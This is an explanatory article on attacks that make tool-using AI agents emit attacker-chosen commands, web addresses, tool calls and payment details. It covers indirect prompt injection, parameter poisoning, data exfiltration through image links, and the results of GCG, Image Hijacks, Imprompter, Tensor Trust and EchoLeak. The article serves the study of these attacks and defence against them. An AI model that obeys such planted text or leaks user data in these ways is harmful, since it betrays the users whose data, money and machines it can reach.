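# Attacker-chosen exact outputs in tool-using AI agents: commands, web addresses, tool calls and payment details

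## How a model's text becomes an action

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In an ordinary chat, a person reads that text and decides what to do about it, so a misleading sentence does harm only if someone believes it. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command, opening a web address, sending an email or paying a bill. Someone who can influence an agent's output can therefore do harm through a command or a bank account number as soon as the software acts on it, even if nobody has read it.

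Security researchers have tested such attacks since 2023, but their results are hard to compare, partly because some attacks need the model to produce one exact string while others succeed with any of thousands of outputs. Following a harmless request through an agent helps explain this difference.

### One request from start to finish

Before a conversation starts, the developer gives the model a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. Arguments are the values passed to a tool, such as a recipient, a file path or an amount. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, defines a weather tool with two arguments: a location, which can be any text, and a unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the equivalent guide for its Claude models, uses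 the example of a user who asks for the weather in San Francisco.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. To get the weather in San Francisco, it writes a response in two parts. The first is a sentence telling the user that it will check the weather there. The second is a tool call, which is output in a set format that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the tool is `get_weather`, and the arguments are "San Francisco, CA" as the location and Celsius as the unit. A separate field in the response records that the model stopped writing because it had called a tool.

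The runtime, the software that reads the model's output and executes its tool calls, then extracts the tool's name and arguments and runs the function that the developer wrote for that tool. In OpenAI's version, the arguments arrive as a single string in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and a parser turns the string into values the function can use. The weather tool returns "15 degrees". The runtime adds this to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either writes an answer for the user or makes another tool call. This loop can run many times before the user sees a final answer.

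"San Francisco" appears twice in the model's response, and the model generated both copies the same way, by predicting likely next tokens. The user reads the copy in the sentence and would forgive a misspelling, but a program looks up the copy in the tool call exactly as written. The copy in the tool call becomes an instruction only because of the format around it and how the runtime handles that format. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also use format to separate text for the user from text for the runtime. According to the specification, as quoted in a bug report titled *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, the model may write a short note for the user before a tool call, and the runtime uses labels in the output to determine which text to show and which to hide.

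If the runtime doesn't recognize a tool call in the model's text, the tool doesn't run. A developer described this fault on the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, in a post titled *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. On questions that needed about five or more tool calls, the runtime parsed the earlier calls correctly, but at some point the agent would write a raw tool call that the runtime treated as the final answer. The run then ended, and the user received the text of the call instead of an answer.

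Runtimes can check a tool call before executing it, but the basic checks only cover its form. If a call lacks the location, the runtime can return an error, and Anthropic says Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments match the schema. Neither measure would catch a wrong value that has a valid form, such as "San Jose, CA" in a request about San Francisco, or an attacker's bank account number with the right number of digits.

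For some tools, the argument is a small program. Anthropic publishes standard tool definitions for a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a text editor and a browser. When the model calls the shell tool, the runtime extracts a string and passes it to the shell, which interprets it again under its own rules. Those rules allow many ways of writing the same command.

Consumers can now use AI agents that take consequential actions. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, and on December 2, 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI says the wallet lets an agent pay without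 access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). For connected apps in general, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking before every action to allowing all actions, and it includes emails and purchases among the actions that may need extra review.

### The attacker, the victim and the planted text

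In the weather example, text reached the model from the developer, the user and the weather tool. Most of the attacks covered here arrive as the tool's text did, in material that the agent fetches or receives while it works. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The attacker cannot type into the user's chat but can write a web page, an email or a document and wait for an agent to read it. The victim is whoever owns the data, money or machine that the agent can reach, usually the user.

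Indirect prompt injection means planting text in material an agent will read in order to change what the agent does. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term and gave an early systematic account of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most work on manipulating chatbots had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt, trying to get a model to break its own rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application which retrieves web pages or processes email lets strangers supply part of the prompt. The planted text might sit on a public page until a search retrieves it, or arrive in the victim's inbox. A user might also copy it from the attacker's site and paste it into the prompt without realizing it is there.

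They demonstrated the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. Planted text could affect whether and how an application called other software, and they compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. Their evidence consisted of worked examples, which showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

Models are vulnerable because they take in the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens" in one context, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. The slides describe every such attack as a pairing of an untrusted source, such as an email or a web page, with a dangerous "sink", such as a shell, a file system or a network connection. Their real-world example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single email make Microsoft Copilot leak files.

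Many injections don't require the model to output any exact text. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, an apartment listing contains planted text meant to make an assistant recommend it regardless of what the user asked for, and any wording of the recommendation would serve the attacker. In a hypothetical case OpenAI gives for its Atlas browser, by contrast, a malicious email gets the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls. The agent can write any subject line and message, but it has to get the address right, or the documents will bounce or go to someone else.

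### Two routes to a chosen output

The target string is the exact text that an attacker wants the model to produce. The attacker can search for an input that makes the model likely to produce it, or plant ordinary text that the model follows as an instruction or copies from.

The search route rests on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its input. If the input is x and the target string consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole string is a product:

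p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The attacker uses an automated search to find a text or an image, called an optimised input, that makes this product large. Longer strings are harder to produce because the probabilities multiply. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, a model that samples from these probabilities will produce the complete string only about 12 percent of the time. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 82 percent of the time. The harmful-strings test of 2023 set this task for chat models and scored it by exact match, which counts success only if the output equals the target string.

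Planting text is much easier for an attacker than using the optimisation techniques typical of attacks on machine-learning models. Greshake and colleagues wrote that prompt injection takes less skill and money than those techniques, and almost no knowledge of the model. The planted text may contain an instruction, which the model follows as if the user had given it, or it may contain no instruction at all. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice in which someone has replaced the supplier's account number. The agent follows the user's request and copies the replaced number into the payment.

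In both variants the target string is already in the model's input, so the model can easily reproduce it exactly. Agents routinely copy long numbers, for example to track a parcel or cancel a booking. Once the model is copying, each token's probability in the formula can be close to 1. It is less certain that the model will first treat the planted text as something to act on. This fits OpenAI's report in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. With an optimised input, the attacker's search may fail, or its result may not work in the victim's conversation, where the surrounding text may differ from the text used in the search.

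### Three kinds of target

The simplest target is a fixed string, such as a complete shell command or a tool call with every argument filled in. The attacker can write it out in full before the attack, and experimenters can compare the model's output with it character by character.

A second possibility is that the attacker specifies only part of the output and the model fills in the rest. For example, an attacker who wants to steal a user's email address from a conversation does not know it, and so cannot specify the whole output. The attacker can instead specify a web address on a server they control, with a gap for the model to fill with the user's data. When the agent opens the link, the request delivers the data to that server. OpenAI has built safeguards against this kind of leak, in which an agent gives away user-specific data "through the URL itself when fetching resources". The server's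 name must be exact, because an error would send the request to the wrong place, but the stolen data may still be useful with a few characters missing.

In the third kind, which researchers call parameter poisoning, the attacker changes one argument in a call that the user wanted. The invoice with the replaced account number is an example. The user asked for a payment, and the agent uses the right tool and pays the correct amount, so a monitor that looks for unexpected actions will find none. Asking the user for approval helps only if the user checks the altered value. OpenAI tells users to review an action carefully before they confirm it. This is sound advice for a purchase from an unfamiliar shop, but few people know their plumber's account number well enough to notice that it has been replaced.

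### How many outputs would work?

These differences depend on the size of an attack's set of working outputs, W, which contains every output that would achieve the attacker's effect. The attacker's real chance of success is the sum of p(y | x) over every y in W, whereas exact match measures the probability of just one member.

Essentially only one account number works for the attacker. Another number of the same length belongs to somebody else or to nobody, so a payment to it earns the attacker nothing. Exact match is therefore a fair test, as long as it ignores differences that the payment software ignores, such as spaces between groups of digits.

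A shell command, by contrast, can be written in many ways. Even for a harmless command that lists the files in a folder, the user can put the options in a different order, give the folder's full path or a shorter one, add spaces, or use another program that prints the same list. No one could write out all the variants in advance, so to find out whether an unfamiliar one works, a tester has to run it on an isolated machine and look at what it does.

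Two hypothetical attacks show how much this matters for measurement. Suppose an attack on a coding agent produces the attacker's preferred command in 5 percent of trials and other commands with the same effect in another 40 percent. The success rate measured by exact match would be 5 percent, even though the attack succeeds in 45 percent of trials. Now suppose an attack on a payment agent causes a payment in every trial, but the money goes to the attacker's account in only 5 percent of them. The measured success rate would be 100 percent if the test checked only whether the agent called the payment tool.

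The size of the set of harmful outputs also depends on the runtime. A command that sends a file to an outside server fails on a machine without a network connection, even if the model writes it exactly. A stranger's account number fails if the payment software accepts only payees the user has already saved. A defense can therefore shrink the set of harmful outputs without changing the model's behaviour, or try to make the model less likely to write them.

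## The harmful-strings test: exact output from chat models

An early test of exact output used chat models rather than agents. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for inputs that bypass a chat model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. To measure their success, they built a benchmark called AdvBench from two lists of tasks.

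The list of "harmful strings" contains offensive or dangerous texts, including threats, profanity, misinformation and discriminatory remarks. One is a threat to hack someone's account and leak their personal information unless they hand over a password. The strings are 3 to 44 tokens long, with a mean of 16, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. Zou and colleagues reported 500 strings, while later studies tested 574.

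The "harmful behaviors" list contains 500 instructions that a model should refuse. An attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, in any words. Deciding this can take human judgment, because models differ in how well they can carry out a harmful request, and a poor attempt still counts.

Zou and colleagues ran their main comparison on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small chat models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) anyone could download. Having the weights let them calculate the probability of any string directly. They tested their own search method, GCG, against three older ones on the first 100 entries of each list.

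| Search method | Vicuna, exact strings | Vicuna, behaviors | Llama 2, exact strings | Llama 2, behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

AutoPrompt got Vicuna to cooperate almost as often as GCG did, but got it to produce the exact string far less often. Judged on cooperation alone, the two methods would have seemed about equally good.

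The Llama 2 results for GCG are harder to interpret, since exact output seems no more difficult there than cooperation. The set-up may explain this. In the strings task, the optimised input was the user's entire message, so the model received no plainly worded harmful request. In the behaviors task, the optimised text followed such a request. GCG could also exceed 56 percent on behaviors. When Zou and colleagues optimised a single input against 25 behaviors at once, it worked on 84 percent of 100 others.

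### The objective and the score

In both tasks, GCG searched for the input x that minimises −log p(y\* | x), where y\* is the target string and p(y\* | x) is, as before, the product of its token probabilities. This quantity is zero when the model is certain to write the target and grows as the target becomes less likely.

In the strings task, y\* was the offensive string. For the behaviors, Zou and colleagues used only an agreeable opening phrase as y\* and left the rest of the answer to the model. They considered using a complete harmful answer but decided against it because many answers would satisfy the request, and the model might be more likely to produce some of them than the one the attacker had picked. The search aimed for a fixed string in both tasks, but only the strings task used that string to judge success.

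Some later evaluations scored attacks by the opening phrase alone, checking only whether a response began agreeably. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) criticises this method because it produces many false positives and overestimates how well attacks work. Its experiments use benchmarks in which a second model judges whether the response contains substantial harmful content.

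Exact match has the opposite fault, since it counts every near miss as a complete failure. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), which studies models that recite their training data, reports an experiment in which none of 145 passages was extracted exactly. Yet in 54 percent of cases at least half of the tokens overlapped with the original, and in 2 percent at least four-fifths did.

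### Length, and how the model picks each token

Suppose a search has raised the probability of every token in the target to 0.95. The probability of getting the whole string is then 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44, for a string of 16 tokens, the AdvBench average. For the longest strings, which have 44 tokens, it is about 0.10. To get a 44-token string half the time, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.984 per token.

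These figures assume that the model samples, picking each token at random in proportion to its probability. Many experiments instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. The model then writes the target string if each of its tokens is the most likely one at its position, given the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.95 must be the most likely, because all the others share the remaining 0.05. So an input that gives each of the 44 tokens this probability produces the string about one time in ten under sampling, but every time under greedy decoding.

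Much lower probabilities can be enough with greedy decoding. If each token in a 16-token target has a probability of 0.4 and every alternative is less likely, greedy decoding always produces the string, while sampling would produce it about once in 2.3 million tries. Greedy decoding can also hurt the attacker. If the first 15 tokens are certain but the last has a probability of 0.45 and another token has 0.55, sampling produces the target 45 percent of the time and greedy decoding never does.

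A success rate measured under greedy decoding is therefore a poor predictor of the success rate against an agent that samples. The two later studies of the AdvBench strings, from 2024 and 2025, both used greedy decoding.

### Attacking a model without its weights

Outsiders don't have the weights of commercial models such as GPT-4, so Zou and colleagues tried to elicit behaviors from them by optimising inputs on open models and replaying those inputs on the commercial ones. With several inputs to try for each of 388 behaviors, they succeeded on 86.6 percent of the behaviors with GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent with GPT-4 and 2.1 percent with Claude 2.

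In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) optimised inputs to produce exact strings on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, then replayed them on the 13-billion-parameter version, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. None of the three produced an exact match. Inputs from the larger Vicuna also produced none on the smaller one.

The difference makes sense given how the two tasks are scored. An input can succeed on the behavior task by pushing a second model roughly towards agreement, but to produce an average string, that model has to rank the correct token first 16 times in a row. Hayase and colleagues also adapted AutoDAN to the strings task. AutoDAN is very good at getting models to comply with harmful requests, but it produced only one of the 574 strings in one mode and none in the other.

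Their own attack queried the target model during the search and used the probabilities it returned. They tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023 that continues whatever text it receives. The model produced 79.6 percent of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0 percent for at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80.

With a 20-token attacker input, the attack worked 97.9 percent of the time on target strings of 20 tokens or fewer, but the rate fell steeply for longer targets. Hayase and colleagues then retried the 39 longer strings that had failed, using a 40-token input and a higher spending limit. The attack succeeded on all 39, at a mean cost of 41 cents.

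Copying accounts for part of these results. The search began from an input that contained the target, or as much of it as would fit, and the model tended to continue repeated text. For 161 of the 574 strings, this starting input produced the target without any search. When the researchers started from random text, they obtained only 2 of the first 20 strings. Copying may also explain the effect of length, since a 20-token input can't hold a full copy of a longer target. Hayase and colleagues suggest that a short input may also leave the search too few choices to control a long output.

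OpenAI's service sometimes gave different outputs for the same input, even with the randomness setting at zero, so only about 90 percent of the successful inputs worked on a second try. The attack also relied on how the service reported token probabilities. OpenAI changed that reporting in March 2024, which made the attack significantly more expensive.

### Prompts in ordinary language

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate search for each string with a trained model, called an investigator, that reads a target string and writes a prompt designed to produce it. Training rewarded prompts that gave the target a high probability. This objective was close to the one used in 2023, but had extra terms that favoured readable and varied prompts.

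For each of the 574 strings, the investigator wrote 25 prompts, and the researchers kept the one that made the string most likely. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, then produced the exact string in 98.8 percent of cases. After the investigator's first stage of training, on ordinary conversations, the rate was only 2.6 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from the later stage, which rewarded success directly. A much smaller investigator, with one billion parameters, did just as well.

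Li and colleagues list the 57 percent from 2023 next to their own figure but warn that the two are not directly comparable, because the target models and the selection of test items differ. GCG's prompts were also often near-gibberish, while the investigator's were in more or less ordinary language. Li and colleagues' example prompts for this task contain the target string and ask the model to return it. The 98.8 percent score is therefore a better measure of whether Llama 3.1 8B will repeat an offensive sentence on request than of how precisely an attacker can steer it from a distance.

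Prompts of this kind also worked better on other models. Those written for Llama 3.1 8B got the exact string from Llama 3.3 70B in 75.8 percent of cases, from GPT-4o in about 10 percent and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11.9 percent. Different models interpret a plain-language request in much the same way, but text tuned to one model's probabilities may be meaningless to another. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can copy a 16-token sentence, so their low rates probably come from refusals.

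### Strings that nothing ran

In all of these experiments, the researchers only compared the model's output with the target string. No software acted on the output, so it could only have harmed a reader.

Exact wording matters little for that kind of harm. Any paraphrase of a threat would also work, so the strings test understates, perhaps by a lot, how often an attacker can get a model to say something vile.

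The test is more useful as a measure of control over the model's words, which is how Zou and colleagues described it. Hayase and colleagues explained why such control might matter for agents. Their example of an exact string an attacker might force was a malicious call to a plugin, an early form of tool, and they also mentioned models that make payments or send email.

The test is an imperfect guide to attacks on agents because it differs from them in two ways, which have opposite effects. Zou and colleagues chose strings that models with safety training would refuse to write if asked directly. Account numbers and most shell commands are not offensive, so an agent has no such reason to refuse them. In this respect, agents should be easier to attack than the chat models tested on AdvBench. But the attacker in the strings task wrote the user's entire message. Someone who plants text in a web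 page or an email controls only part of the input, which also includes the user's real request, and this should make agents harder to attack.

Another limit is that every model in these string experiments dates from 2023 or 2024. The results show what attackers could do to those models, but they don't give a success rate for attacks on the agents people use at the end of 2026.

### "Access granted"

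For models released since then, OpenAI has reported results on a much shorter exact output, the phrase "access granted". The test comes from *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), which collected attacks from an online game. Players wrote instructions that told a model to say "access granted" only to someone who entered a secret code. Other players tried to break in, either by getting the model to reveal the code or by making it say "access granted" without the code. The paper calls the second kind of attack prompt hijacking.

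Length hardly matters when the target is two common words. The phrase is harmless to read, so the only reason for a model to refuse it is the instruction it was given. The outcome depends on whether the model follows that instruction or the attacker's text, as in most attacks on agents. Unlike the AdvBench strings, the phrase also stands for an effect, because producing it in a real system might open something.

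OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a version of this test called "phrase protection". OpenAI noted that gpt-5-main, the faster of the system's two main models, had become worse on its tests of conflicting instructions, and promised a fix. Later that month, OpenAI (2025) published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models and OpenAI's o3 scored a perfect 1.000 at keeping a password secret. On phrase protection, which OpenAI considered harder, the Claude models matched or slightly exceeded o3 and o4-mini.

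Attacks from the Tensor Trust game still sometimes worked in 2026. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini resisted 86 percent of them when the user's text conflicted with the system message, which holds the highest-ranking instructions, and 76 percent when it conflicted with the developer's message, which ranks one step lower. After additional training on such conflicts, the rates rose to 94 and 91 percent.

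Such rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to make GPT-5-Mini break simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding certain words. Only 1.5 percent of attempts succeeded, but the testers averaged about 33 attempts per task and could revise each one based on the last, and they eventually succeeded on 36 percent of the tasks. An attacker who plants text in a web page may get only one try at each victim, though the same page can reach many victims.

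In one of OpenAI's illustrations of this research, the attacker's text arrives in the result of a tool call. The original GPT-5 Mini outputs "ACCESS GRANTED". The version with additional training ignores the planted text and reports the next scheduled event.

Deciding what counts as a successful attack is a problem even when the target is only two words. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) keeps the target phrase in English for every language it tests, and counts an attack as successful if the phrase appears anywhere in the response. *IHEval* (2025) uses a similar check and reports that it wrongly counts a defense as failed when the model refuses access but quotes the words "Access Granted" while explaining its instructions. A human reader would count that refusal as a successful defense.

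The right verdict depends on the software that reads the response. A lock that opens whenever the phrase appears would also open for the refusal, but one that opens only when the response is exactly the phrase would stay shut. No lock was connected to these models, so the researchers had to choose a rule themselves. They have less to decide when the target is a web address, because the network already determines which server an address leads to.

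## Web addresses and tool calls: image hijacks and Imprompter

An attacker who steals data through a web address needs the server's name to be exact but can tolerate errors in the rest, as in the earlier example of the stolen email address.

### Pictures that control what a model writes

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA, an open model that takes in images as well as text. They used an automated search to adjust a picture's pixels until the model wrote what they wanted, whatever the user had asked. They were thinking of a future personal assistant that reads private email, browses the web and acts through software commands. A picture on a web page might be enough to take control of such an assistant.

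In the "specific string" test, the model had to write one fixed sentence telling the user to download a guide from a malicious website. In the "leak context" test, it had to write a call to an email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient, a fixed subject line, and a body containing whatever the user had just typed.

Bailey and colleagues scored the fixed sentence by exact match, as in the AdvBench strings test, ignoring only spaces at either end. They chose this strict standard because a garbled address would not lead to the attacker's site and odd-looking output might make the user suspicious. For the email call, the fixed parts had to match character for character, and the body had to include the user's entire message. They tested each picture with 1,000 user requests that had not been used in the search.

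| What the attacker could change | Fixed sentence | Email call with the user's text |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture, without limit | 100% | 100% |
| Each colour value, by up to 32 steps out of 255 | 100% | 96% |
| Each colour value, by up to 8 steps | 99% | 73% |
| Each colour value, by up to 4 steps | 94% | 80% |
| Each colour value, by up to 2 steps | 0% | 0% |
| A patch in a fixed place, 7% of the picture | 95% | 4% |
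| A patch in a random place, 51% of the picture | 98% | 0% |
| No picture, 32 tokens of optimised text (GCG) | 13.5% | 0% |

The small fixed patch nearly always produced the sentence but hardly ever the email call. Bailey and colleagues think the call is harder because the model has to write a perfect template and copy the right text into it. The success rates depend on the search as well as on the model. The email call succeeded less often with a limit of 8 steps than with a limit of 4, even though the looser limit permits every picture that the tighter one does.

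Exact match understates how well the text attack worked. On average, the model's output was about 12 single-character edits away from the target sentence, and most responses contained the whole sentence, with the address intact, followed by some wrong tokens. The extra tokens might have put off a human reader but would have made no difference to software that opens any address it finds. On the email call, the output was about 94 edits away on average and usually failed to fill in the template, in which case an attacker would have received nothing.

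The rule for the email body was also stricter than an attacker would need, since an email containing nine-tenths of a private message is still a leak. The experiments leaked nothing, because the email tool was imaginary and the researchers only inspected the text.

The pictures worked only on models used to optimise them. Those made for LLaVA never succeeded on BLIP-2, another image model, and vice versa. A picture optimised for both LLaVA and a third model succeeded 99.8 percent of the time on LLaVA and 80.6 percent on the third model, but never on BLIP-2.

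### How displaying a picture sends a message

Many chat applications let a model include pictures in its answers. The model writes markup containing the picture's address, and the user's browser fetches the picture from that address and displays it in place of the markup.

Suppose an answer about Paris includes a picture called `tower.jpg` on a server called `images.example`. The browser requests `tower.jpg` from the server, which will probably log the request. If the model writes the user's phone number in place of the file name, the browser requests that instead, and the phone number ends up in the log. The request delivers the data even if the server has no picture by that name.

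Displaying an image can leak data without the user clicking anything, and the developer may not think of it as a tool. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists images among the routes that researchers have used to get private data out of AI systems. It also lists clickable links, which leak data only if the user clicks, and tool calls, such as one that writes to a public code repository.

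### Imprompter

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) used the image route against commercial products. Their optimised input was text that looks like gibberish in several languages. In their main scenario, a job applicant finds this text in an online prompt collection, described there as a way to polish cover letters, and pastes it into a chat that contains personal details. The answer looks empty but contains a fully transparent one-pixel image, and the request for that image sends the applicant's details to the attacker's server.

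The model had to write a valid call to a server with a fixed name and fill the rest of the address with words it chose from the conversation, so that part varied. Fu and colleagues tested image markup and web-browsing tools on three open models, each with its own tool-call format.

Fu and colleagues scored the form and content of each output separately. The form was correct if the output contained a well-formed call to the attacker's server, whatever words followed the server's name. For calls that passed, they measured the share of extracted words that came from the conversation. They also had GPT-4o judge whether the words revealed anything important about the conversation, and in this score they counted malformed calls as failures. This last score comes closest to an overall success rate, but they considered GPT-4o an unreliable judge and treated its verdicts as secondary.

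For comparison, they wrote a plain English instruction for each target. The table compares each instruction's results, from three tries on each of 100 conversations, with those of the optimised text that most often got the form right.

| Model and route | Correct form, plain | Correct form, optimised | Useful content, plain | Useful content, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, image | 86% | 90.0% | 38.3% | 83.7% |
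| GLM-4, browser, first address format | 32.3% | 92.4% | 0% | 91.5% |
| GLM-4, browser, second address format | 63.6% | 87.0% | 40.0% | 73.0% |
| GLM-4, image | 0% | 89.6% | 0% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, browser | 72.3% | 81.6% | 70.7% | 78.3% |

On Mistral Nemo, a plain English instruction produced the right form 86 percent of the time, and optimising the text added only four points. Optimisation there mainly made the content more useful and hid the text's purpose from the victim. With GLM-4 and images, the plain instruction never produced the right form, while the optimised text did so in nine cases out of ten. Each result for a plain instruction comes from a single hand-written example, so a different wording might have scored higher.

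Fu and colleagues also optimised pictures for PaliGemma, a small image model. Given these pictures, the model produced correctly formatted tool calls 82 to 88 percent of the time.

They then tested the texts on LeChat, Mistral's chat product, where usage limits allowed only one try per conversation. On 98 general conversations, an optimised text produced the correct form 84.7 percent of the time and useful content 66.3 percent of the time. A text designed to extract personal data, tested on 25 conversations about job, visa and similar applications, produced the correct form every time. Of the terms it sent out, 70.4 percent were personal data (the attack's precision), and these made up 41.2 percent of the personal data in the conversation. The success rate of nearly 80 percent in the paper's abstract matches the precision on the researchers' own copy of the model (79.8 percent), not on LeChat.

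With the plain instruction, LeChat produced output in the correct form in only 44 percent of conversations, but those outputs contained slightly more of the personal data (48.2 percent) than the ones produced with the optimised text. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of personal data an attacker could expect to get per conversation, which is about 21 percent with the plain instruction and 41 percent with the optimised text.

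A well-formed call can also carry no useful data. On ChatGLM, a Chinese chat product, one optimised text produced well-formed calls in 96 percent of trials but extracted no personal data, because the model kept sending a term from the attack text. Occasionally an agent wrote the right string but put it inside a code block, which applications display as text, so no request went out.

Unlike the image hijacks, these texts worked on systems the researchers could not inspect, probably because LeChat ran Mistral Nemo, whose weights Mistral had published. Fu and colleagues warn that the attack may not transfer to a company's model that has no similar open version.

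### When the software guarantees the form

Since then, model developers have made it much easier to get the form of a tool call right. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* presented strict tool use as a public beta in November 2025 and warned that, without such a feature, Claude could write malformed JSON or leave out required fields. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Strict tool use*, the setting guarantees that the tool's name is valid and the arguments match the schema.

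At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the schema, and the model picks from those that remain. If a booking tool requires a whole number of passengers, Claude can write 2 but not the word "two". When the schema allows only one token, that token's probability becomes 1.

This helps an attacker too. Suppose a call to the attacker's server consists of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.98. The model writes the complete call with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. If the schema fixes 20 of those tokens, only the 10 in the address remain uncertain, and the probability rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

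Strict mode prevents malformed calls, but it does not by itself make the model call a tool. When the attacks on LeChat and ChatGLM failed, the agent had usually just listed keywords in plain text. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains how developers can combine settings so that the model always calls one of the tools and follows the schema. The attacker then only has to influence which tool the model picks and what values it writes. If an argument can be any text, the attacker's address satisfies the schema as well as the user's does.

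A schema can also hinder the attacker. Just as the weather tool described earlier accepts only two units of temperature, a developer could write a schema that accepts only three listed addresses. In strict mode, the model could not write any other address. This would suit a tool that contacts a few known services, but not a web browser, which needs to open addresses that nobody listed in advance.

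The guarantee does not cover Anthropic's ready-made tool sets for operating a computer or a browser in the versions labelled August 1, 2026, because those versions do not accept the strict setting. It also does not cover image markup, which is part of the model's ordinary answer and not a tool call.

### Agents that operate a browser

A browser agent can click and type as well as open web addresses, so an attacker has more actions to target. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, optimised text for an attacker to hide in a web page. Their agent combined Llama 3.1 8B with Browser Gym, a research framework that gives the model a text version of the page, extracts the action from the model's reply and converts it into a Python function call.

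For each of five real websites, they optimised one text and tested it with 200 different user requests. They measured how often the browser carried out the attacker's action and how often the reply contained the target string word for word. The action ran in at least 83 percent of cases on every site. On chess.com, where the target was a statement that the task was impossible, the word-for-word rate was significantly lower, mainly because the model often used double quotation marks where the target had single ones. Python accepts either, so the action still ran, but the reply did not count as a word-for-word match.

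The agent was more likely to do as the user asked, rather than what the attacker wanted, when the request had one obvious action, such as clicking a logo to return to the home page. In other failed attacks, the model began its reply by reasoning about the goal and never wrote the attacker's target.

Johnson and colleagues also searched for a single text that would make the agent leak the user's login details on any site. With the text they found, the agent leaked both the username and the password on seven of the eight login pages used in the search, but on only three of eleven new ones. On six of the eleven new pages, it leaked at least one of the two.

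These results come from a small model released in 2024, and the texts did not work on the two other models that Johnson and colleagues tried. How an agent reads a page also matters. Some agents read a page's code, others a simplified text version and others a screenshot, according to *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark with 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain planted instructions. Text that is invisible on the screen may reach one kind of agent and not another. *BrowseSafe++* also warns that scores on earlier benchmarks may not predict performance in use, because attacks on real websites can differ from those in the tests.

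Sometimes an attacker does not need the model to write a web address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one such case in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. A user does something private on one website and then visits another, while the agent still has the first site's data in its history. An attacker can plant text on the second site instructing the agent to write that data into the page, for instance in a form or a comment. Because the user has already opened the destination, the model only has to get the data right.

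Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. An agent that reads both sites can copy data between them without breaking the policy as the browser applies it. Wang and colleagues tested five browsers and six models, mostly on artificial web pages, and found such transfers throughout. Some happened without an attacker. For example, if a page displays part of another site in a frame and the user asks for a summary in a text box, the agent may copy private content from the frame into the box. Checking where the data came from and asking the user for confirmation reduced the violations to zero in their tests.

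### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw found in 2025, used the image route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office product that answers questions by searching an employee's email and documents. An attacker sent the employee an email containing planted text. If Copilot retrieved that email when the employee later asked a question, its answer could include a picture whose address contained company data. The employee's software fetched the picture automatically.

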